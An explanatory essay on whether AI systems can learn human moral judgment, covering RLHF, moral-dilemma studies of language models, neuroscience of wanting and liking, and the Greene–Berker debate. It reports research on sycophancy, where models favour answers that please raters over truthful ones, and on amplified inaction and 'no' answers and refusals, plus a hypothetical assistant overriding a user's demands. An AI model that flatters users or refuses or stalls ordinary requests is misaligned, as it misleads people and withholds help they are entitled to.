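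Simpler programs have used parts of the idea. In 2019 Bart Bussmann and colleagues built artificial agents that estimated how good another agent's situation was from how good it would be for themselves, and included this estimate in their own decisions. This reduced the harm they did to others in small grid worlds. But the designers built in both the ability to recognise another agent and the rule that its welfare counts, so the programs did not have to solve the grounding problem. Such an agent will also misjudge anyone whose needs differ from its own.

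A fairer test of Byrnes's theory would put simulated agents in a shared world, with bodies that can be damaged and crude detectors for each other, but no built-in concept of another's pain. If the theory works, the agents should begin to help injured companions after being injured themselves. They should gradually stop helping if the experimenter leaves learning on while they watch others suffer. Success would show that the mechanism can work in principle, but not that human brains use it.

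## Can a model learn human moral judgment without the brain's mechanism?

Developers of language models have mostly ignored both innate drives and the problem of inferring rewards from behaviour. They train a program on what people have written and said about right and wrong, then use it to predict what people would say about a new case. This requires no theory of compassion or of the vmPFC. People already ask these programs for advice on real decisions, but it is unclear how much a program can achieve by matching people's judgments without modelling how people reach them.

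### From predicting text to answering moral questions

A language model starts out as a program that predicts the next word. Developers run it on an enormous amount of writing and, after each guess, adjust its internal numbers to make the correct word slightly more probable. Much of that writing contains moral opinions, in novels, advice columns and quarrels on internet forums. A model will do better at continuing "She read her sister's diary, which was" if it gives "wrong" a higher probability than "kind". Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) point out in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* that, because of this training, models tend to reproduce the most common patterns of word use.

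Researchers can extract some of this moral information directly. In the sentence representations of BERT, an early language model, they have used acts such as killing and helping to find a direction that separates wrong from right. *Moral Association Graph* describes how a new phrase gets a moral score between −1 and +1 from its position relative to this direction.

A program that only predicts text makes a poor adviser, since it may continue a question with more questions. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare two answers and pick the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score *r* such that

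probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*A − *r*B)))

This is the softmax formula again, applied to raters' choices between answers. Developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

This also infers a reward function from choices, so it has the weakness that Armstrong and Mindermann identified. The scores reflect whatever led raters to choose an answer, including the pleasure of being told they are right. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) describes one result, sycophancy, in which models favour answers that appeal to human evaluators over truthful ones.

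### Delphi and the first high correlations

In 2021 Liwei Jiang and colleagues released Delphi, a language model trained on about 1.7 million moral judgments of everyday situations. People who checked its answers accepted about 92 per cent of them. Delphi labelled killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save your child acceptable, and killing a bear to please your child wrong. But users soon found that adding pleasant words to a question could change its answer, and it labelled genocide acceptable if this made everybody happy.

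Two years later, Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 scenarios with people's average ratings and found a correlation of 0.95. That is very high, but correlation doesn't measure differences in scale. If people rate four acts −2, −1, 1 and 2, and a model rates them −4, −2, 2 and 4, the correlation is a perfect 1, although the model's ratings are twice as extreme. Averages also hide disagreement. An act that everyone rates 0 has the same average as one that half of them rate −4 and the other half +4.

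Takemoto (2024) found similar differences of scale in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*. He gave several models dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an experiment in which people chose whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. The models broadly shared people's preferences for sparing humans over pets and more lives over fewer, but their choices tended to be more uncompromising.

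### The same dilemma with different labels

Oh and Demberg repeated Takemoto's experiment with Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, and obtained almost identical results. Then they changed the labels on the two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". The model almost always chose (B) or gave no valid answer, and its apparent preferences about age, sex, social status and so on almost entirely reversed.

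They also found that Takemoto's method distributed the characters' attributes unevenly between the two labels, so a habit of choosing one label could look like a preference for saving the young or the old. When they balanced the scenarios, some models showed no significant preference on several dimensions, and small changes in wording could still shift the preferences of every model they tested.

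The models were accurate, however, in cases without a dilemma, even when the wording changed. So they had learned something about which outcomes people consider bad. They became unreliable when considerations conflicted, which is when people need to integrate them.

### A preference for doing nothing

People tend to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm allowed by doing nothing, a tendency psychologists call omission bias. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared this bias in people and models in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. The models had to emulate people's decisions or advise on them. They were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*.

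The first study used 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans. When a rule conflicted with the greater good, the models usually endorsed inaction, and did so more strongly than people. The second study, with 474 people, replicated this and found that most models also favoured the answer "no", which people did not. In an example from 404 Media, someone is on an important call while their roommate has a serious problem. A model might answer "no" both when asked whether to leave the call and help and when asked whether to stay on it. Both biases appeared in a third study, with 491 people and everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit.

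Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without the additional training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, and concluded that the biases probably come from that training. If so, more human feedback may not make models' judgments more human. One possible explanation is that raters mark down a chatbot more for recommending drastic action than for recommending nothing, even if they would take that action themselves.

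Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tested more models on 218 dilemmas, each in two versions. In one dilemma, a driver has hit a deer and a friend can put it out of its misery. In the first version the friend waits for the driver's word, and the model has to say whether the driver should give it. In the second the friend is about to go ahead, and the model has to say whether the driver should stop him. A model that answers "no" both times lets the deer suffer in one version and die in the other. These are the results for eight of the thirteen models:

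| Model | Inaction in both versions | Action in both | Same outcome in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30% | 5% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 5% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| GPT-4o | 6% | 9% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18% | 0.5% | 82% |
| Grok 4.3 | 12% | 15% | 73% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25% | 2% | 73% |

Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same family, but newer models were not clearly better than GPT-4o, released in 2024. Grok 4.3 shows why a low rate of inaction is not enough, since it recommended acting in both versions even more often.

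Inaction is always the "no" answer in this test, so a model with a general tendency to answer "no" would appear to favour inaction. Cheung and colleagues had already found this tendency. The test also had no human comparison group, so the percentages don't show whether current models are still more biased than people.

To select contested dilemmas, Lee and colleagues had a language model answer 657 dilemmas in the role of five kinds of moral philosopher, and kept those in which at least two of the philosophers consistently favoured opposite outcomes. On average, the eight models in the main test chose inaction in both versions for 30 per cent of these dilemmas and 12 per cent of a sample of the rest. As with the self-driving cars, inconsistency was greater where moral considerations conflicted.

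In the main test, the models had to answer without reasoning. Asking them to think step by step cut the average rate of double inaction from 30 to 14 per cent. But the rate of double action rose from 6 to 14 per cent, which offset about half of this improvement. When models had to give a tentative answer before arguing against it, double inaction rose to 40 per cent. Lee and colleagues suggest that an early answer leads the later reasoning to justify it.

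### Famous dilemmas and unfamiliar cases

*Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports how two OpenAI models answered 1,000 requests for advice on each of the two trolley dilemmas, the switch and the footbridge. GPT-4o recommended throwing the switch 42 per cent of the time and never recommended pushing the man. The reasoning model o1-mini recommended throwing the switch 99 per cent of the time and pushing the man 40 per cent of the time, and it refused to answer the footbridge question a third of the time. Better reasoning did not bring the model closer to most people's view that pushing the man is wrong.

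These dilemmas are also so famous that a model's training data probably includes them many times, with commentary, so fresh questions are a better test. ETHICS, a collection of moral questions published by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues in 2020, includes a harder set from which they removed many questions that contained superficial cues. Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, trained four older language models on the ETHICS questions about everyday morality. Their best result was 92 per cent on the ordinary test but 79 per cent on the harder set, where guessing would give about 50. Part of the success on ordinary questions may therefore come from cues in the wording.

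A model's explanation of its answer is weak evidence that it has understood the case. In *A moral Turing test*, participants often struggled to tell GPT-3.5's moral justifications from people's. They also agreed more with a justification when they believed a person had written it, whoever the real author was.

### Whose judgments does the model predict?

Suppose 60 per cent of people approve of the nurse who reported her colleague and 40 per cent condemn her. A model that always gives the most common answer will approve every time, so it will be wrong about the 40 per cent who condemn her. Varying the answer doesn't solve this. GPT-4o advised against using the switch in 31 per cent of requests, so two users with the same question could get opposite advice for reasons unrelated to either of them. To represent disagreement, a model would have to predict who approves and who condemns.

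Differences between cultures raise the same problem. Oh and Demberg cite an analysis of Delphi which found that its principles matched liberal Western views, such as putting autonomy before community. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) describes a test that compared models' answers to self-driving-car dilemmas in different languages with the preferences of each language's speakers. The models' preferences differed from the speakers' and changed with the language. A model's answers can therefore vary between languages without matching the differences between cultures.

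### Learning values from human similarity judgments

A model might handle new cases better if it grouped them as people do. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) tested whether grouping cases this way helps a program learn values faster and do less harm while learning.

A simple version of their mathematics shows why it might. Suppose a program has learned that people rate stealing a coin at −40 and refusing to pay a taxi driver at −30, measured from the middle of the scale. If a new act is equally similar to both, the program predicts

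score = *c* × (−40 − 30) / (1 + *d*)

where *c* is the new act's similarity to each known act and *d* is the similarity of the known acts to each other. With *d* = 0.4 and *c* = 0.7, the prediction is −35, and the program will avoid the act. If it wrongly takes *c* to be 0.1, the prediction is −5, and it may well try the act to see what happens.

Wynn and colleagues wrote 50 short descriptions of actions. They asked 200 people to rate the actions for morality and nine other qualities, such as fairness, loyalty and popularity. Another 200 people rated how similar pairs of actions were. The researchers also got similarity scores from about 20 language models. The models' scores correlated only modestly with people's, from 0.06 for an old model to 0.40 for GPT-4. The researchers then ran a simple learning program with each model's scores. In each of 1,000 rounds, the program chose one of ten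 actions and received people's average rating of that action as a reward. Afterwards it had to choose among 25 actions it had never tried.

Programs that used more human-like similarity scores learned more effectively. For morality, the correlation between how human-like the scores were and average reward was 0.36 during learning and 0.63 on the new actions. Programs with more human-like scores also chose far fewer new actions that people rated below the midpoint (−0.69), but they chose slightly more such actions during learning (0.14). Wynn and colleagues explain that these were mostly just below the midpoint, and that the same programs chose far fewer very bad actions. So for morality, the claim of safer learning depends on how bad the chosen actions were, rather than on how many fell below the midpoint.

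A control experiment showed that the kind of similarity matters. A program that used people's similarity ratings chose 38 bad actions in 1,000 turns while learning about morality, compared with 594 for a program that treated descriptions of similar length as similar.

The benefit was much smaller when nine chatbots did the task directly. Most chose fewer than one immoral action on average, which left little room for improvement, and the correlation with reward fell to 0.1. The method is also limited to 50 actions and to average ratings from English-speaking Americans. Still, the results suggest that a program can gain something from how people think without any information about their brains. People's similarity ratings are behavioural data, which are much cheaper to collect than brain scans.

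### Language models and brain scans

Karpov and colleagues tested whether brain data would help as well. They used scans from a 2013 experiment by Jorie Koster-Hale and colleagues, in which people read about intentional and accidental wrongs and rated how immoral each one was. Karpov's team gave the same stories to three language models and used each model's internal activity to predict the readers' brain activity. The correlation between predicted and actual brain activity was that model's brain score.

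The scores were low, and training didn't raise them significantly. The best model, DeBERTa, scored 0.271 before any moral training and 0.273 after training on both ETHICS and the scans. Adding the scans also didn't improve accuracy on ETHICS. Scores were no higher for regions linked to moral reasoning and to thinking about other minds than for visual regions, which served as a control. Any similarity between the models and the brains was therefore probably not specific to moral judgment.

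These models were small by current standards, and Karpov and colleagues think larger sets of brain data are needed. Comparisons outside morality have worked better. *High-level visual representations in the human brain* reports that a language model's representations of scene captions predicted activity across much of the visual system while people looked at the scenes. But *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations* identifies a weakness that could matter for morality, because readers often need word order to know who hit whom.

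Even a high brain score would be only a correlation, so it would not show that the model and the brain combine considerations by the same procedure.

### Is prediction enough?

The best argument for ignoring the mechanism is that people predict each other's moral judgments without knowing how the brain produces them. A woman can tell that her brother will find a remark cruel without having heard of the TPJ. If a model predicts moral judgments as well as she does, it is hard to see what knowledge of the brain's circuits would add. The larger models in Lee's test became more consistent without help from neuroscience.

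However, the woman has a human brain. She may predict her brother's reaction partly by imagining the remark and noticing how it makes her feel, in which case she is using the mechanism without understanding it. A language model has to rely on its training data instead. That may make little difference for insults between siblings, which are common in novels, but it could matter for a kind of wrong that hardly anyone has written about. This objection is plausible, though people are not very good at unfamiliar cases either. For example, the participants who imagined the trolley game show misjudged what people would think of the real one.

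A more serious objection is that the training data mostly record what people say. In Bostyn's experiment with mice, what people said did not predict what they did. Models show signs of this gap. In Cheung's dilemmas about self-interest and the common good, they were more altruistic than the human participants. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4o cooperated too much in economic games and responded too little to incentives. The reasoning model o3-mini came closer to maximising its payoff, so neither model is a good guide to what people do with money at stake.

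But this objection is about the data, which developers could supplement with records of real choices. It is a reason to study the brain only if brain data improve predictions in ways that more behavioural data cannot.

Researchers could test this by writing several hundred new cases after a model's training had ended, including kinds of situation that are rare in print. They would put each case, in more than one wording, to the model and to people from several cultures. They would also have some participants make choices with real money and real shocks. The agreement between two random halves of the participants shows roughly how well any model could do. If the halves correlate at 0.9 and the model also reaches 0.9 in every wording and culture, neuroscience could hardly improve predictions of average judgments. If the model reaches 0.9 on familiar cases but 0.6 on unfamiliar ones, it has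 not fully learned human moral judgment.

To test whether knowledge of the mechanism helps, researchers could train one copy of the model on brain recordings, or on a theory of how people combine considerations, and another on extra behavioural data that cost as much to collect. The knowledge would have helped if the first copy did better on unfamiliar cases or on choices with real stakes. Karpov's study was a small step towards such a comparison and found no gain from the scans. More and better behavioural data currently look like the safer choice for predicting what people say, but nobody seems to have run the comparison for predicting what they do.

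## Would a full account of the brain say which values to model?

Suppose researchers could calculate from a woman's brain what she would choose, feel and say about right and wrong in any situation. A designer could then predict her behaviour without guessing how she turns wants into actions. But the calculation would include several quantities that might each be taken for her values, and these would sometimes conflict.

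### Wanting and liking

An animal can enjoy something without seeking it, though people usually assume that they want what they enjoy. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge began to separate wanting from enjoyment in rats in the 1980s. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one, which gave him a measure of enjoyment that did not depend on what they chose. He and his colleagues destroyed nearly all the dopamine-releasing fibres in some rats' brains. These rats stopped seeking food and would have starved if nobody had fed them, yet they still licked their lips when sugar touched their tongues. In later experiments, mice with unusually high dopamine ran faster towards a sweet reward but showed no more sign of enjoying it than other mice.

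Berridge calls the two processes wanting and liking. Wanting depends heavily on dopamine, while liking depends more on the brain's own opioids and related chemicals, which act on a few small sites. In 1993 he and Terry Robinson proposed that addictive drugs make the wanting system oversensitive, so that an addict craves a drug more and more without enjoying it more. In 2020 Shelley Warlow, Berridge and colleagues produced an extreme case by stimulating cells in the amygdala whenever a rat approached a rod that gave electric shocks. Some rats kept going back to touch the rod.

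Lip-licking is only indirect evidence of pleasure, and nobody knows exactly how it relates to what a rat feels. But the experiments show that an animal can pursue something without liking it. So a signal that drives choice doesn't reliably measure how good the outcome is for the chooser.

### Three candidates for a person's values

A designer could build a model of someone's values from her drives (what her brain moves her to pursue), from experienced reward (what feels good when she gets it), or from reflective endorsement (what she would approve of after careful thought). In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described two addicts who crave their drug, one who wishes the craving did not move him and one who is content that it does. The wanting signal might be the same in both men's brains, even though only the second endorses his craving.

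Nina, for example, has smoked for twenty years and wants to stop. An AI system arranges her evenings and can read three scores from her brain for each option:

| Evening | Wanting | Enjoyment | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in and smoke | 8 | 2 | −5 |
| Go to a concert | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| Visit her mother in a care home | 1 | −1 | 8 |

A system that followed her drives would order the cigarettes before she asked. One that maximised her enjoyment would book the concert, and would never take her to see her mother if something more pleasant was available. One that followed her considered judgment would take her to the care home, and might refuse to buy cigarettes even when she demanded them. Many people would find that refusal overbearing.

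Adding up the scores does not avoid the choice, because the result depends on how they are weighted. With equal weights, the concert wins with 14 points, against 8 for the visit and 5 for smoking. If endorsement counts three times as much as the others, the visit beats the concert by 24 to 22. Nina's brain has its own way of combining these signals, since she ends up doing something. But if the designer treats whatever she does as what she values, she can never act against her values.

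The scores would also change. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* points out that many rewards shrink as a need is met, so water means little to someone who has just drunk. It also calls the roadmap's single "reward function" a simplification, because what people find rewarding changes with their stage of life and social setting. The designer would have to decide whether to hold Nina at seventy to the values she had at forty.

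Reflective endorsement looks like the best of the three, because it allows that a craving or a pleasure may be a mistake. But what a person endorses depends on how he reflects. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) describes someone who smokes only because he wrongly believes it is nearly harmless, and leaves open whether an AI should serve what he wants or what he would want if he knew the truth. Correcting that one false belief seems reasonable, but it is harder to say how much else he should learn, and in what form. A table of death rates and a film of a cancer ward may both be accurate and still affect him differently. With a complete account of his brain, we could predict what he would endorse after seeing either, but not determine which endorsement came from thinking the matter through properly.

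### Can the origin of an intuition discredit it?

Neuroscience might help with this last question if it could show that some moral intuitions do not deserve trust. Joshua Greene and the philosopher Peter Singer think that it can, at least with the help of psychology. They start from Greene's dual-process theory, which ties deontological judgments to feeling and utilitarian ones to reasoning. Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, reconstructs their best argument in roughly these steps:

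1. The emotional process behind deontological intuitions responds to whether a harm is "personal", as when someone pushes a man off a footbridge.
2. Whether a harm is personal in this sense makes no moral difference.
3. So the process responds to something that makes no moral difference.
4. So deontological intuitions have no real authority, while utilitarian ones keep theirs.

Greene accepts this as a fair version, though he would conclude only that the findings cast doubt on deontological judgments but not on utilitarian ones.

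Berker objects to almost every step. He challenges the first with a case from the philosopher Frances Kamm, in which a trolley is heading for five people seated on a giant turntable. Pushing the turntable saves them but crushes a bystander. Kamm thinks this is permissible, even though the harm is personal by Greene's original definition. If some other feature explains why people object to the footbridge case, that feature may matter morally, in which case the second step would fail. The last step also works only if utilitarian judgments have no similar fault. A critic could say that they ignore something important, such as the fact that the man who dies gets nothing in return for the five lives.

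His main objection is that the neuroscience adds nothing to Greene's argument. The argument would be the same if the aversion to pushing came from a region for reasoning and the counting of lives came from the amygdala, the reverse of what Greene claims. The aversion would still be suspect if pushing makes no moral difference, and sound if it does. The argument depends on what people's judgments respond to and whether that matters morally, and a brain scan does not settle either.

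Berker also argues that showing a judgment is emotional does not show that it is wrong, because emotions may be a good way of noticing what matters. He adds that an evolutionary origin does not discredit deontological intuitions in particular, since the capacity for utilitarian reasoning evolved too.

### Greene's answer

In *Notes on “The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience” by Selim Berker*, a reply circulated as work in progress, Greene (2010) concedes that no scientific finding yields a moral conclusion without a moral premise, and that his argument does not strictly require neuroscience. But he maintains that the science is still useful. For example, research suggests that a defendant's race affects the decisions of juries in capital cases. Anyone who thinks that race should not matter must conclude that some of these decisions are unfair. They could not draw that conclusion without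 the research, even though the research does not supply the moral premise.

His second example concerns the origin of a feeling. A half-brother and half-sister meet as adults and fall in love, and in Greene's version both are sterilised. People's disgust at incest may have evolved because it prevented genetic disease in children, a danger that is absent here. If so, and if harm in the ancestral past does not make an act wrong today, the disgust is a weaker reason to think this act wrong. Greene concludes only that there is no reason to think the couple are doing wrong unless somebody can justify the prohibition in another way.

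For the trolley problem he relies on an experiment in which separate groups judged four versions of the footbridge case. Thirty-one per cent approved of pushing the man by hand and 33 per cent of pushing him with a pole. When a switch opened a trapdoor beneath him, 59 per cent approved if the switch was beside him and 63 per cent if it was further away. So people object much more when the killer uses muscular force on the victim, though almost nobody, whatever their moral theory, thinks this should matter.

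This is a good argument that something is wrong with people's judgments, but it does not show which judgments are wrong. A person could become consistent by accepting the push or by condemning the trapdoor too. 41 per cent of people rejected the trapdoor with the switch beside it, so force cannot be their only objection. Greene acknowledges that people also care whether someone is used as a means to save others, which many philosophers think does matter.

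Greene returns to the dual-process theory to argue that deontological intuition is responsible for the difference in people's judgments. Someone who only counts lives would treat all four versions alike, so counting lives cannot be causing the difference. But this follows from what counting lives is, and again no one needs to look at the brain to know it. As Königs (2018) notes, Berker's criticism makes both the dual-process theory and the scans unnecessary to the argument.

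Another of Greene's arguments relies more on how the mind works. He compares moral intuitions to a camera's automatic settings, which work well for the situations that shaped them. Intuitions develop through trial and error, in a person's own experience, her culture's or her ancestors'. Nobody has that kind of experience with a problem such as climate change, so it would be surprising if intuition handled it well. He concludes that people should switch to deliberate reasoning for such problems. Greene returns to this argument in *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2014).

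How the brain acquires its evaluations does matter here. If Cushman is right that people attach stored values to actions, those values could persist where the actions no longer do harm. But deliberate reasoning about consequences requires a person to decide first which consequences matter. Someone who sets aside her gut feelings about climate change still has to decide how much the welfare of people born in 2150 should count.

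So Berker is right about the brain scans, and Greene is right that facts about psychology can change a moral view when people combine them with a premise they already hold. May and colleagues similarly think that neuroscience can help to debunk or support particular moral beliefs, given some moral assumptions, but that verdicts on moral thinking as a whole are likely to fail. The remaining disagreement is about how many contested beliefs will turn out like the juries' decisions, where nearly everyone shares the premise, and how many like the footbridge case.

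### Churchland and the missing "ought"

David Hume noticed that writers on morality tend to slide from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be. Purely factual premises do not entail a moral conclusion, so even a perfect description of Nina's brain would not entail that a machine should take her to the care home. That conclusion also requires a moral premise, such as "machines should serve what people endorse on reflection".

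Patricia Churchland accepts the logical point but thinks philosophers have made too much of it, because most practical reasoning is not deduction. A person with a terrible toothache concludes that she ought to see a dentist, and nobody accuses her of a fallacy. Churchland argues that people solve moral problems in the same way, by weighing many considerations until they find something that works well enough. The brain's attachment circuits, which she sees as the basis of morality, ensure that people care about themselves, their children and their friends. Given those cares, some ways of settling a dispute or sharing food are better than others as a matter of fact.

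This is a believable account of how people reason, but the toothache is an easy case because almost everyone who has one wants it to stop. Cases where people's natural reactions conflict are harder. Churchland herself ridicules the inference that hating people with deformities is right because it is natural. Yet if a brain circuit produces such hatred, that circuit is as much a fact about the brain as the one for parental care. On Byrnes's theory, a single circuit produces both compassion and spite.

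She could reply that people's cares can correct one another. The hatred makes life worse for its victims and their families, and most people care more about this harm than about indulging the hatred. Many moral changes probably happen this way. But it works only for people whose better cares are stronger. In a community where hatred is stronger, following the strongest care would mean giving in to hatred, and a critic who says the community is wrong must appeal to something besides the strength of its feelings. A designer who copied whatever care was strongest would have the same problem.

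### Should an AI share human values?

Even if everyone agreed on what human values are, that would not mean a machine should have them. A person's hunger is good for her because it gets her to eat. An assistant with the same hunger would want lunch for itself, but she needs one that wants her to have lunch. The same applies to the wish for status, which is in limited supply.

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* makes this point by comparing people and AI systems to species. Two species that compete for the same niche often come into conflict, or one displaces the other, so it suggests that people and AI systems would do better in complementary roles. It recommends screening the brain's reward functions to leave out aggression, the pursuit of power and sycophancy, while still borrowing some features. For example, if a machine's rewards faded as it got more of something, just as water becomes less rewarding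 as a person drinks, it would have less reason to turn the whole world into paper clips.

Sarma and colleagues put more weight on resemblance to the human mind. They want AI systems that can acquire human values, and they suggest that people would understand a very capable machine more easily if its architecture were similar to the mind's. The two proposals are partly compatible, because a machine could understand human values in detail and think in a recognisably human way without having every human motive. They differ over motives that are useful to a person but dangerous in a powerful machine.

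However, screening requires a standard, and the brain's reward functions do not provide one. Whoever does the screening has to judge which effects of a drive are good.

Hou and Green (2023), in *Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment*, try to derive a standard from ethical argument instead of brain data. They propose five values: human survival, its continuation across generations, society, education and truth. They argue that if people chose the opposite of any of these, humanity would die out and nobody would be left to value anything. This shows that human valuing depends on the five conditions, but not that it ought to continue, though few people would dispute that it should. In practice, the five values are too general to decide most cases. All three of Nina's evenings, for example, are compatible with human survival. Hou and Green themselves say that developers would have to turn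 the values into more specific principles.

### What brain science could change

Nina reaches for cigarettes as eagerly as ever, so she can't tell from her behaviour that she has almost stopped enjoying them. If a recording showed that her wanting was still 8 but her enjoyment had fallen to 2, she would have a new reason to distrust the craving. She might also learn that she dreads visiting her mother far more than she dislikes being there. Both discoveries could change what she endorsed, for reasons she would recognise as good, but neither would determine what she should value.

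A better account of the brain could expose other mistakes of this kind. An employer might learn that an applicant's accent was affecting his judgment of her honesty. Designers could also learn when a proposed value, such as equal concern for every stranger, is more than people can manage. In each case someone already holds a standard, and the science shows where a feeling or choice departs from it.

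Some questions would remain even if Nina knew everything about her brain. Her mother has an interest in the visit too, and a record of Nina's brain would show only how much Nina cares about that interest. How much the mother's loneliness should count when a machine plans the evening depends on what people owe each other, and the machine could not settle that by reading both their brains.
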